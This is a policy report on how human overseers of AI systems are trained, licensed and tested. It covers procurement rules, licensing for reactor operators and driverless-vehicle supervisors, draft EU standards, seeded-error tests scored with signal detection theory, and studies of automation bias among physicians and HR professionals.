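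Purchasing checks help enforce the clinical safety officer role. NHS buyers assess digital products against the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, and *Clinical Safety Officer (CSO) Support*, a page by the consultancy 8fold Governance, describes a named officer as essential for meeting them. NHS England also requires suppliers to have a risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log. A manufacturer without these can lose a sale even if its product has not harmed anyone.

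Manufacturers can hire the officer from outside, and 8fold Governance markets this service as impartial expertise. An outsider may well find it easier to object than a colleague of the developers, but still depends on the manufacturer for fees, just as consultants who validate models for banks depend on the banks.

Both standards are under review. The public consultation for NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The review is partly a response to advances in AI, according to SCSC, a British club for specialists in safety-critical systems. It follows 11 focus groups with manufacturers, healthcare providers and clinical safety officers.

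### What a contract can make the supplier deliver

In the United States, a second memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchasing. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from the end of September 2025. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), a database entry added in May 2026, lists the memo as current guidance and mentions no replacement.

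M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21, which include operator training, but it has no specific term on that training. A benefits agency could therefore make the supplier provide a course, or run one itself using the supplier's information.

The memo covers testing the product in much more detail. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time for independent evaluation. The agency has to use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier. If it tested the fraud software on 2,000 past claims and found 150 wrongful flags, it could also use some of those 150 as seeded errors to test its officers, although M-25-22 doesn't suggest this. The agency would already have done the hardest part, which is finding the errors.

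The memo also exempts some AI. If a contractor processing claims chooses to summarise them with a chatbot, it doesn't govern the chatbot, although the agency can write a disclosure requirement into the contract. Common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors, are also exempt.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI purchasing, updated in March 2025, are voluntary templates that a public body can attach to a contract, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version makes many of the AI Act's requirements for providers contractual obligations to the buyer. The supplier must provide instructions and technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and put oversight measures in place before delivery. Those measures can include training the buyer's staff.

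A public body can use these clauses now, although the Act's own rules for most high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027. It can also enforce them itself, without waiting for a market surveillance authority to act. How well it can do so depends on the main agreement, which covers matters the clauses leave out, such as payment and liability. An agency that has already paid in full has less leverage if the supplier never delivers the promised course.

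IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, guides the buyer through the purchase, from defining the problem and evaluating suppliers and their products to negotiating and monitoring the contract. The standard does not by itself require the supplier to give overseers anything. It can help the benefits officer indirectly, because an agency that evaluates the software carefully may discover the problem with shared addresses and insist on a warning.

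That depends on someone involved in the purchase thinking of shelters. M-25-22 tells agencies to convene a team with varied expertise and suggests fields such as law, privacy, data and civil rights. It doesn't list the officers who will use the system, who are probably the most likely to recognise the shelter's address, but agencies can add them.

Even a very good contract covers only part of what an overseer needs:

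| What the officer needs | What the supplier can owe | What stays with the agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the system | Error rates, known weaknesses and clear instructions | Making sure officers understand them |
| Training | A course and practice cases | Choosing the officers and checking what they learned |
| Power to intervene | Controls for rejecting a flag or stopping the system | Permission to use them without being penalised |
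| Time | An estimate of how long a proper check takes | Caseloads that allow for it |
| Warning of changes | Notice before an update | Retraining the officers |

An agency could try to move some of these responsibilities to the supplier by contracting for a result, such as a promise that officers who finish the supplier's course will catch at least 80% of wrongful flags in a test. Most suppliers would resist, with good reason, because the agency selects the officers and sets their workload. A supplier might accept a narrower promise covering a test under agreed conditions, much as a device manufacturer tests its product with representative users. But it couldn't reasonably guarantee how officers will perform on the job, where they may be tired or rushed.

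### Strong penalties, but no pass mark

Some of these rules name tasks an assessor could observe, such as an officer interpreting a flag, rejecting it or changing a decision. Canada's draft adds reviewing recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The clinical safety officer's work produces a hazard log, which another expert could check for missing hazards.

None of the rules sets a pass mark for officers on these tasks, although M-25-22 encourages agencies to hold new versions of a system to performance standards and return to the old version if the new one falls short. Ben Green's 2022 survey of government policies on human oversight found little evidence that people can do the oversight these policies expect of them, so it is risky to assume that trained officers would meet such a standard.

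Agencies also mostly assess their own staff. In the United States, M-25-21 requires someone who took no part in developing a system to review it, and Canada's directive requires outside experts to do so at the higher impact levels. Neither requires a similar review of the officers who oversee the system. An agency that wanted an outside view could have the same reviewers watch a few officers work through cases with known errors.

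A US agency must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, and Canada's 2023 directive allowed for consequences for both institutions and individuals that didn't comply. But these consequences apply when someone breaks the rules, and an agency can train and assess its staff as M-25-21 requires and still have an officer who misses most wrongful flags. If a shelter resident wins an appeal, the agency must correct that decision, but the memo doesn't require it to retest the officer who stopped the payments.

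## Occupations in which the overseer must hold a licence

In a few occupations, employers cannot decide alone who is competent. Germany sets qualifications for people who supervise driverless vehicles. The United States examines everyone who operates a nuclear reactor and sets minimum training and practice for doctors who interpret mammograms. Only reactor operators hold a licence created for the overseer's job, but all three sets of rules can bar unqualified people from the work.

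### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act have allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a "technical supervisor", the closest existing case of a legally defined overseer of an automated system. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise particular manoeuvres, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. Germany created the role to satisfy the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty on road traffic, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly, but the system must alert them when it needs a decision.

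Suppose a parked lorry blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line. Because that would break traffic law, the shuttle stops somewhere safe, turns on its hazard lights and suggests a way round. The supervisor must assess the suggestion, and must approve it if the shuttle's data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the shuttle must not carry it out. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving system when it signals the need, assess warnings about its condition and contact the passengers after a safety stop.

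The condition about data is useful because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to reject an output but doesn't specify what they should do with one they cannot judge. The German supervisor has no duty to approve a manoeuvre they cannot judge, and the shuttle stays where it is.

The implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets four requirements for the supervisor:

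- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training on the vehicle;
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- reliability, which the authority judges from a criminal record certificate and driving records. More than three penalty points disqualify a candidate.

Supervisors may use assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle or its driving system. Each course ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated malfunctions. The ordinance does not require supervisors to take the course or the test.

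The authority enforces these rules by approving a vehicle's operating area only if the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, has qualified staff. The keeper must report staff changes immediately, and the authority must revoke the approval if it learns that the keeper no longer meets the staffing conditions. A bus company that lost its only qualified supervisor would therefore have to replace them or stop running its shuttles.

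The ordinance does not set a pass mark for the assistants' test or require an independent examiner. The manufacturer, which wants its customers to keep running its vehicles, provides the course, and the supervisor records who completed it. The provisions on supervisors also do not limit how many vehicles one person may oversee. If 50 shuttles each need help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes, the supervisor has 50 minutes of work in every hour. When several requests arrive together, passengers must wait or the supervisor must hurry.

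Germany also lacks experience with the role in regular service. On 27 April 2026, no vehicle in the country held an operating permit for Level 4 automation, which means a vehicle can drive itself in defined conditions and bring itself to a safe stop. The authorities had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or 4, but supervising tests of autonomous driving is a different job, because the test permits require a supervisor on site and permanent monitoring.

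### Reactor operators in the United States

Anyone who operates the controls of a US nuclear power reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the tests in *Operators' Licenses* (1987), known as Part 55 and amended many times since.

The written examination samples 14 subjects, including reactor theory, safety systems and emergency procedures. For senior operators, who direct the others, it can cover up to seven more. The NRC's examination standards set the pass mark at 80%. Applicants also take an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a simulator session. The test samples 13 tasks, such as responding to alarms, explaining instrument readings, controlling the reactor in an emergency and working with the rest of the control room team.

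This test can reveal whether an operator notices that a machine is wrong. For example, an instrument might show a normal water level while a tank is draining. The operator must notice that other readings conflict with it, decide which to believe, and then act. An overseer of AI faces a similar problem when a plausible output conflicts with other evidence.

The simulator must respond as the plant would in normal operation and in the accidents it was designed to reproduce. If applicants use it to gain required experience, its model must also match the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator and correct any discrepancies.

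Companies that run nuclear plants may write and mark the written examination, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve the questions. They may also draft the operating test, but the NRC (1998) decided to keep conducting and grading it independently because it considered the test the most performance-based part of licensing. An applicant who fails must wait two months before reapplying, six months after a second failure, and two years after each later one.

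The licence covers only the named plant and specified controls. To keep it active, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts at most two years. If they fail, the NRC can require more training before they return to licensed duties. It can also suspend or revoke a licence, for example if the holder's conduct endangers the plant. Otherwise the licence expires after six years or when the operator leaves the employer.

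Part 55 does not mention AI, but its examinations draw on a systematic analysis of the operator's duties, which can take new equipment into account. If a plant installed an AI tool for diagnosing faults, that analysis should cover deciding when to distrust the tool, and the simulator should reproduce the tool's mistakes. The details may soon change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from February, lists a planned revision of Part 55 and separate rules for advanced reactors and microreactors.

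### Doctors who interpret mammograms

US mammography rules define competence mostly by training and practice. Section 900.12 of the FDA's mammography regulations requires a doctor who reads mammograms to have a state medical licence and either certification by a medical specialty board or three months' formal training in mammography. The doctor also needs 60 hours of mammography education and must have read 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months.

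To stay qualified, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and complete 15 hours of continuing education every 36 months. A doctor whose numbers fall too low must stop reading independently. To resume, they must read 240 examinations under supervision, or enough to bring the total back to 960, whichever is fewer.

The rules also require eight hours of training before a doctor independently reads images from a new "mammographic modality", meaning a new technique for imaging the breast. A doctor trained only on ordinary digital mammograms needs these hours before reading tomosynthesis images. Software that marks suspicious areas on existing images does not appear to be a new modality, so this rule would not require a doctor to train before using it, though the manufacturer may offer a course.

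That result is strange. Automation bias matters because AI can change the doctor's decision, whereas tomosynthesis changes what the doctor sees.

Reading 960 examinations can give a doctor little practice at finding cancers the software misses. If all were screening examinations and five in every thousand patients had cancer, the doctor would see about five cancers in two years. If the software missed one in five, the doctor would have only one cancer to find without its help. The doctor would see many more false marks, so the experience would mostly teach them to dismiss marks.

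The rules require each facility to measure performance by following up positive mammograms and calculating figures for each doctor, including the rate of cancers found. But the regulations set no minimum rate, and the numbers are too small to show much about a doctor who reads few cases. With 480 examinations a year and the same cancer rate, a doctor who detects 80% of cancers would find 1.9 a year on average and one who detects 60% would find 1.4, a difference that chance would easily hide.

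### What each regime measures

| | German technical supervisor | US reactor operator | US mammogram reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence of competence | Engineering qualification and manufacturer's course | Written and operating tests | Training hours and number of examinations read |
| Pass mark for performance | None in the ordinance | 80% in the written examination; graded operating test | None in the federal rules |
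| Outside check | Authority examines certificates | NRC conducts the operating test | Inspectors examine the facility's records |
| Effect of a new system | Assistants train on significant changes | Training and simulator must keep up with the plant | Eight hours for a new imaging method, apparently none for AI |
| If the person falls short | The operating area can lose its approval | Retraining, suspension or loss of the licence | No independent reading until requalified |

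Only the reactor regime has all four elements of a testable requirement. The other two have real consequences, but these depend mainly on paperwork. For example, a German authority can shut down a shuttle service because its supervisor has the wrong degree, but it has no test results that would show whether a supervisor with the right degree approves dangerous manoeuvres.

### Why reactors are easier to license for than most AI

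A reactor operator's job is fairly stable, because the physics stays the same and plants plan major modifications well in advance. A provider of AI software may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the new version may make different mistakes even if the interface hasn't changed. An overseer could therefore pass a test on weaknesses that the software no longer has a month later.

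Examiners know many of the failures that a reactor operator must recognise, and engineers can say which responses are safe. Some AI errors, such as a garbled transcript of a job interview, are just as clear, but others, such as an unfair shortlist of candidates, are often less clear.

Simulating faults to test an overseer is easier for AI than for reactors. Reactor operators need a simulator because an examiner can't damage a real plant to see how they respond, but an employer can run hiring software on stored interviews at little cost. The employer still needs to know which scores are wrong, and must include enough ordinary cases to make the test realistic.

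The United States has fewer than 100 commercial power reactors, so the NRC can approve tests for each plant. Licensing can also work on a much larger scale when the rules are much the same everywhere, as they are for the millions of car drivers whom governments test. Overseers of hiring software would probably be harder to test, because thousands of employers might use the same software with different jobs, instructions and staff, and a good answer in an interview for a warehouse job may be a bad one for a shop manager.

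### The argument over licensing AI overseers

Licensing would fix a serious weakness in the AI Act and US government rules, which let an organisation choose its own overseers and be the first to judge them. An outside examiner would not benefit from passing a weak candidate. A licence might also give overseers more authority at work, because an employer could replace a stubborn one only with another licence holder. And if most candidates failed, the regulator would learn that human oversight was not working before the public had to depend on it.

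Testing every overseer would take a lot of staff time. If a retailer has 200 managers who review interview scores and each test takes half a day, one round takes 100 working days. Testing after every quarterly update would take 400 working days a year, not counting the examiner's time. A regulator could require retesting only after updates that change the system's errors, but someone would first have to identify those updates.

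Qualifications can also restrict hiring without improving safety. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), a response by Germany's digital industry association to the draft ordinance, made this objection to requiring technical qualifications for assistants. The final ordinance accepts experience, training and a practical test for them instead. Bitkom's members would save money on staff without the requirement, but the objection is reasonable. An engineering degree helps someone work out why a shuttle stopped, but it is much weaker evidence that they will notice a cyclist behind a lorry before releasing the shuttle.

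The evidence that credentials predict how well people detect AI errors is also weak. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. This objection is weaker against a licence based on performance, provided that the test includes convincing wrong outputs. Even then, people may be more careful during a test than in routine work, and serious reactor accidents are too rare to show how well the NRC's tests predict an operator's response to one.

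Licensing therefore makes most sense where many overseers use the same system, its errors are clear and a mistake can do serious harm. Driverless vehicles and mammogram software fit this description, and perhaps a national benefits agency's fraud detector does too. A regulator could follow Germany in making permission to operate depend on having qualified staff, but require a practical test marked by an independent examiner instead of a degree. A general licence for hiring managers would be premature while experts can't agree on which shortlists are wrong, but a narrower test could check whether managers notice a bad transcript.

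## How an overseer's ability can be measured

An organisation can judge its overseers by checking records or by testing the people themselves. Langer and colleagues place these methods on a range from cheap checklists, which an overseer can pass without catching any errors, to more expensive experiments, which record the errors that overseers catch.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can't find out what an overseer misses by using a longer checklist. Langer and colleagues note that an auditor could keep adding items indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. A limit on shifts is probably a good idea, since tired people miss things, but an auditor who has confirmed the limit still doesn't know what a rested overseer misses.

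Compliance work can also omit testing of overseers without anyone arguing against it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's requirements into 11 groups and lists ways to verify each. It calls a method a "control" if it examines processes and safeguards, and a "test" if it measures performance. All seven of its methods for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. Its methods for technical robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks. A company that used only this list would test how its software withstands attacks but not whether its overseers notice wrong outputs.

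Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with an experiment where the checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but checklists rarely give unclear results because they record simple facts, such as whether the manager took the course. A company with complete records and an incompetent overseer would therefore never run the experiment. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm. A hospital would then test the people who check insulin doses, however good its paperwork was.

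A test with seeded errors measures how many bad transcripts a manager catches, and it takes fairly little effort to run. It won't show why the manager misses the others, or which of two screen designs would help.

### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, that could give more detail about such tests. It began as part of EN 18229-1, the draft mentioned earlier, which also covered logging and transparency. They have since split that draft into three.

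DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has about 13 pages on human oversight, according to its contents list. They cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do about overload, and when to review who does the overseeing. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on "testing for automation bias" and on training material for overseers.

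The clause on testing is promising because Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But the passages on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for sample sizes or pass marks.

Only one heading mentions competency, and it concerns the people who manually review matches in remote biometric identification. Another clause covers those reviewers' independence, which might clarify what "separately" verifying a match means in the Act. Judging by the headings, the general provisions on competence are less detailed. The competency requirements that VDE expected in the instructions for use may partly make up for this, although the software firm would decide how demanding they are.

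DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a final version by early December, but the last steps could be quick. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, CEN and CENELEC's technical board decided in October 2025 that key AI drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry-stage vote was positive. A drawback of this faster process is that small groups of already active experts may do the final drafting. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

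ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard that will offer guidance on human oversight of AI systems, is also unfinished. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the standard's comment period, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. The same data sheet lists a published European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but the people who oversee AI systems do not yet have one.

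### What a harmonised standard would change

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard for the AI Act, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

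The citation creates a "presumption of conformity". If the software firm in the hiring case follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. The firm may choose not to follow the standard, but it would then have to show by other means that the system meets those requirements.

This would help the software firm much more than the retailer. *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter. Article 14 is in that section, but Article 26, which requires the retailer to appoint a competent person, is in Section 3. So even an excellent standard would not create a presumption that the hiring manager is competent. The draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems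 on the market or put them into service, according to the scope in BSI's British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. An authority could still consult the standard to judge what a careful retailer would do.

### Spain's forced-error mode

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has proposed something closer to a real test. Its non-binding guide to human oversight, revised on 10 December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot scheme with companies. The guide suggests that providers build in a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would then use this mode before launch and in training, and analyse how people respond.

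In one of the guide's examples, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the right one. In another example, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

AESIA also recommends that training include an evaluation to check that people have absorbed it. In the insulin example, the hospital would pay special attention to training and evaluation whenever a new version arrived. A quiz could satisfy this recommendation, whereas the forced-error mode requires people to do the job.

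The guide specifies a performance that can be observed and makes the deployer the assessor, although the deployer may prefer not to find out that its staff are poor overseers. The guide sets no pass mark and no consequence for failing. It also focuses on how people respond to the deliberate errors and doesn't tell the deployer to count good outputs that people reject.

### Scoring hits and false alarms

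Suppose the retailer tests a manager on 200 recorded interviews, and bad transcripts have made 20 of the scores wrong.

| | Manager rejects the score | Manager accepts the score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong score | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound score | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The manager is right about 176 of the 200 scores, or 88%. A manager who accepted every score without watching any videos would be right about 90% of them.

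Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, replaces this figure with two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong scores that the manager rejects, 14/20 = 0.70. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound scores that the manager rejects, 18/180 = 0.10. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the theory for overseers because it separates sensitivity (how well they can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report them).

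The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but a correct output can look odd and a wrong one can look fine. In the simplest version, the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of output, and the two curves have the same width. The overseer rejects an output when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion.

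Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion below it. For this manager, *z*(0.70) = 0.524 and *z*(0.10) = −1.282, so *d*′ is about 1.81 and *c* is about 0.38. A *d*′ of zero would mean the manager couldn't tell wrong scores from sound ones. The positive *c* means the manager leans towards accepting scores.

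The same manager could get very different results simply by becoming more suspicious:

| Criterion, with *d*′ fixed at 1.81 | Wrong scores caught, of 20 | Sound scores rejected, of 180 | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38 | 14 | 18 | 88% |
| 0 | 16 | 33 | 82% |
| −0.38 | 18 | 54 | 72% |

The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives a similar example from memory research, in which two people with the same *d*′ of 2.0 score 84% and 74%.

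The manager could therefore meet a rule that required only a 90% catch rate without any gain in ability, by rejecting 54 sound scores instead of 18. To catch more errors without rejecting more sound scores, the manager needs a higher *d*′, perhaps through training or better information about the audio. If *d*′ is adequate but *c* is too high, it may be enough to change the instructions or stop penalising overrides. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which of these to fix.

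The right criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When one score in ten is wrong, the best *c* is 0.38 if missing a wrong score is about 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, and −0.38 if it is about 18 times as bad. The employer or a regulator has to choose this ratio, because it can't be derived from statistics.

A test should also record what the overseer decides after rejecting the AI's output. Under the most demanding standard of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe, the person and the AI together must do better than either alone. The software alone got 20 scores wrong. Suppose the manager correctly reassesses the 14 applicants whose wrong scores they caught. If they also correctly reassess the 18 applicants whose correct scores they rejected, only the six missed errors remain. If they misjudge all 18, there are 24 wrong results, and the retailer would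 have done better without a manager. AESIA's insulin example deals with this by making the doctor supply the correct dose.

None of these figures isolates automation bias, because a manager may also miss a bad score because they judge interviews poorly. The retailer could have the manager assess comparable interviews without seeing scores. If the manager judges 18 of 20 applicants correctly without a score but only 14 of 20 when the score is wrong, deference to the score is a likely cause.

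Even then, the manager may not be to blame. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act does too little to address design and context as causes of automation bias. A test that allows ten minutes for each interview is of little use if the manager normally has two.

Asking how sure the manager is of each answer may also help. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for measuring how well people judge debates, combines *d*′ with a measure of whether their confidence tracks their accuracy. A manager who is often wrong but knows when to doubt their own answers can pass difficult cases to a colleague.

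### How many errors a test needs

Twenty errors are too few to estimate the manager's hit rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. The interval for the false-alarm rate is narrower, at 0.06 to 0.15, because the manager saw 180 sound scores. The interval for *d*′ runs from about 1.2 to 2.4.

Shorter tests are less reliable. The hiring test suggested at the start of this report required a manager to catch at least eight of ten seeded errors. A manager who catches 60% of errors in the long run would pass by luck about one time in six, and one who catches 80% would fail about one time in three.

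Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 90% of errors. An overseer whose true rate was exactly 90% would catch *n* errors in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so the overseer must catch 29 errors without a miss. If the regulator allows one miss, the test must contain 46 errors.

| Detection rate to support | Errors to catch without a miss | Outputs to review if 1% are wrong |
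| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 |

The last column shows the reason for seeding errors. If 1% of interview scores are wrong and each video lasts 20 minutes, the manager would need about 967 hours, or roughly half a working year, to review 2,900 interviews. Somebody else would also have to check all 2,900 to find out which scores were wrong. If the retailer seeds one error in every ten interviews, the test shrinks to 290 interviews and 97 hours. That is still more than two weeks' work, so the retailer would have to use short extracts or accept less certainty.

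The no-miss rule would also exclude many good overseers. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row.

An employer could gather evidence gradually by testing a manager on three seeded errors a month. That would give 36 results in a year, although the software might have changed by then. The employer could also pool results across staff. Testing twenty managers on ten errors each would give a fairly precise average, which the employer could use to judge whether its oversight works overall but not to identify weak managers. Reader studies used for medical devices have the same limitation.

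Short tests still work well for finding the worst overseers. A manager who catches three errors out of 20 would almost certainly catch fewer than half in the long run, so an employer can act on that result without running a test with 29 errors.

Counting errors is less useful for assessing an operator who watches a system run. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. Catching a fault ten minutes into a demonstration is weak evidence that an operator would catch one in the sixth hour of a shift, so the test has to last long enough to show whether the operator stays alert when bored.

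### Where seeded errors mislead

Errors invented for a test can be too easy to spot. Anybody would notice a transcript full of nonsense, but a real transcription fault might drop the word "not" and leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Real past errors make better tests, but an organisation only knows about the ones that somebody noticed. The test therefore leaves out the errors that everyone missed, which are probably the hardest to spot, so the measured hit rate will tend to overstate the overseer's ability. The retailer could find some of these missed errors by having specialists recheck a random sample of the scores that its managers accepted.

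People who know they are being tested also look harder for errors. If one test output in ten is wrong, they soon learn to expect errors, while a manager who sees one wrong output in a hundred at work gets used to accepting outputs. The criterion measured in the test may therefore be lower than the one the manager applies at work. Sensitivity may differ less between the two settings, though boredom and time pressure can reduce it too.

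Hiding seeded errors in ordinary work would solve much of this. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. But AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments, because in live use they could cause a real error. If a manager failed to catch a false score of 41, an applicant could miss out on an interview, and a false insulin dose could seriously harm a patient.

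The retailer could reduce the danger by having the software reveal each seeded error before any decision takes effect. That works in hiring, where a decision can wait until the evening, but not where an output takes effect within seconds. Using fictional applicants would be safer still, though managers might learn to recognise them. Staff who know about the scheme might also mistake a real fault for another test and not report it.

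For some tasks, no one can seed errors because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness, and common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The shortlist described earlier fails the 80% threshold because four of ten men but only three of ten women get interviews. But if eight of the men and six of the women were qualified, and only qualified people were invited, the shortlist would be fair by a standard that compares interview rates among qualified people, since half of them in each group got an interview.

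A manager who flags this shortlist scores a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. The retailer could ask a panel of lawyers and recruiters to label a set of shortlists in advance, but the manager's score would then measure agreement with the panel.

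## Whether training makes overseers better at catching errors

Rules that require overseers to be trained assume that training helps them catch errors. To test this directly, researchers would train some people and not others, show both groups the same outputs, including some with known errors, and compare how many errors each group catches. The main studies so far vary something else, such as whether the AI's advice is right or how long a doctor has practised, so they only partly test the assumption.

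### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the patients. Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the answers.

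Physicians given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because both groups had sound advice for three of the patients. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was also optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants did so.

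The course may still have helped, since everyone had taken it and untrained physicians might have done much worse. A related trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all its participants, so it can't show whether training helps. Qazi and colleagues didn't include a group without AI, so the physicians who scored 73.3% might have done better or worse on their own. Their trial was also small, and half of the suggestions given to the altered group were wrong, far more than a doctor would normally meet.

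The result still weakens the case for any rule that accepts a course certificate as proof of competence. The physicians' twenty hours of training was probably more than most employers would offer, and the course covered the skill they needed, critical evaluation of AI output.

### Warning people that a system is biased

Training courses often consist largely of warnings, and two experiments suggest that warnings alone do little to help people catch errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

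The other experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

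One group of professionals worked alone, and another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Users of the fair AI showed no such preference, while users of the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. No group used the generic AI without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but it did not prevent discrimination.

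Gaudeul and colleagues don't think automation bias explains this, because the professionals relied little on the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The researchers call this reluctance to rely on a machine's advice algorithm aversion. But even a slight influence on each decision reversed the gender gap over thousands of decisions.

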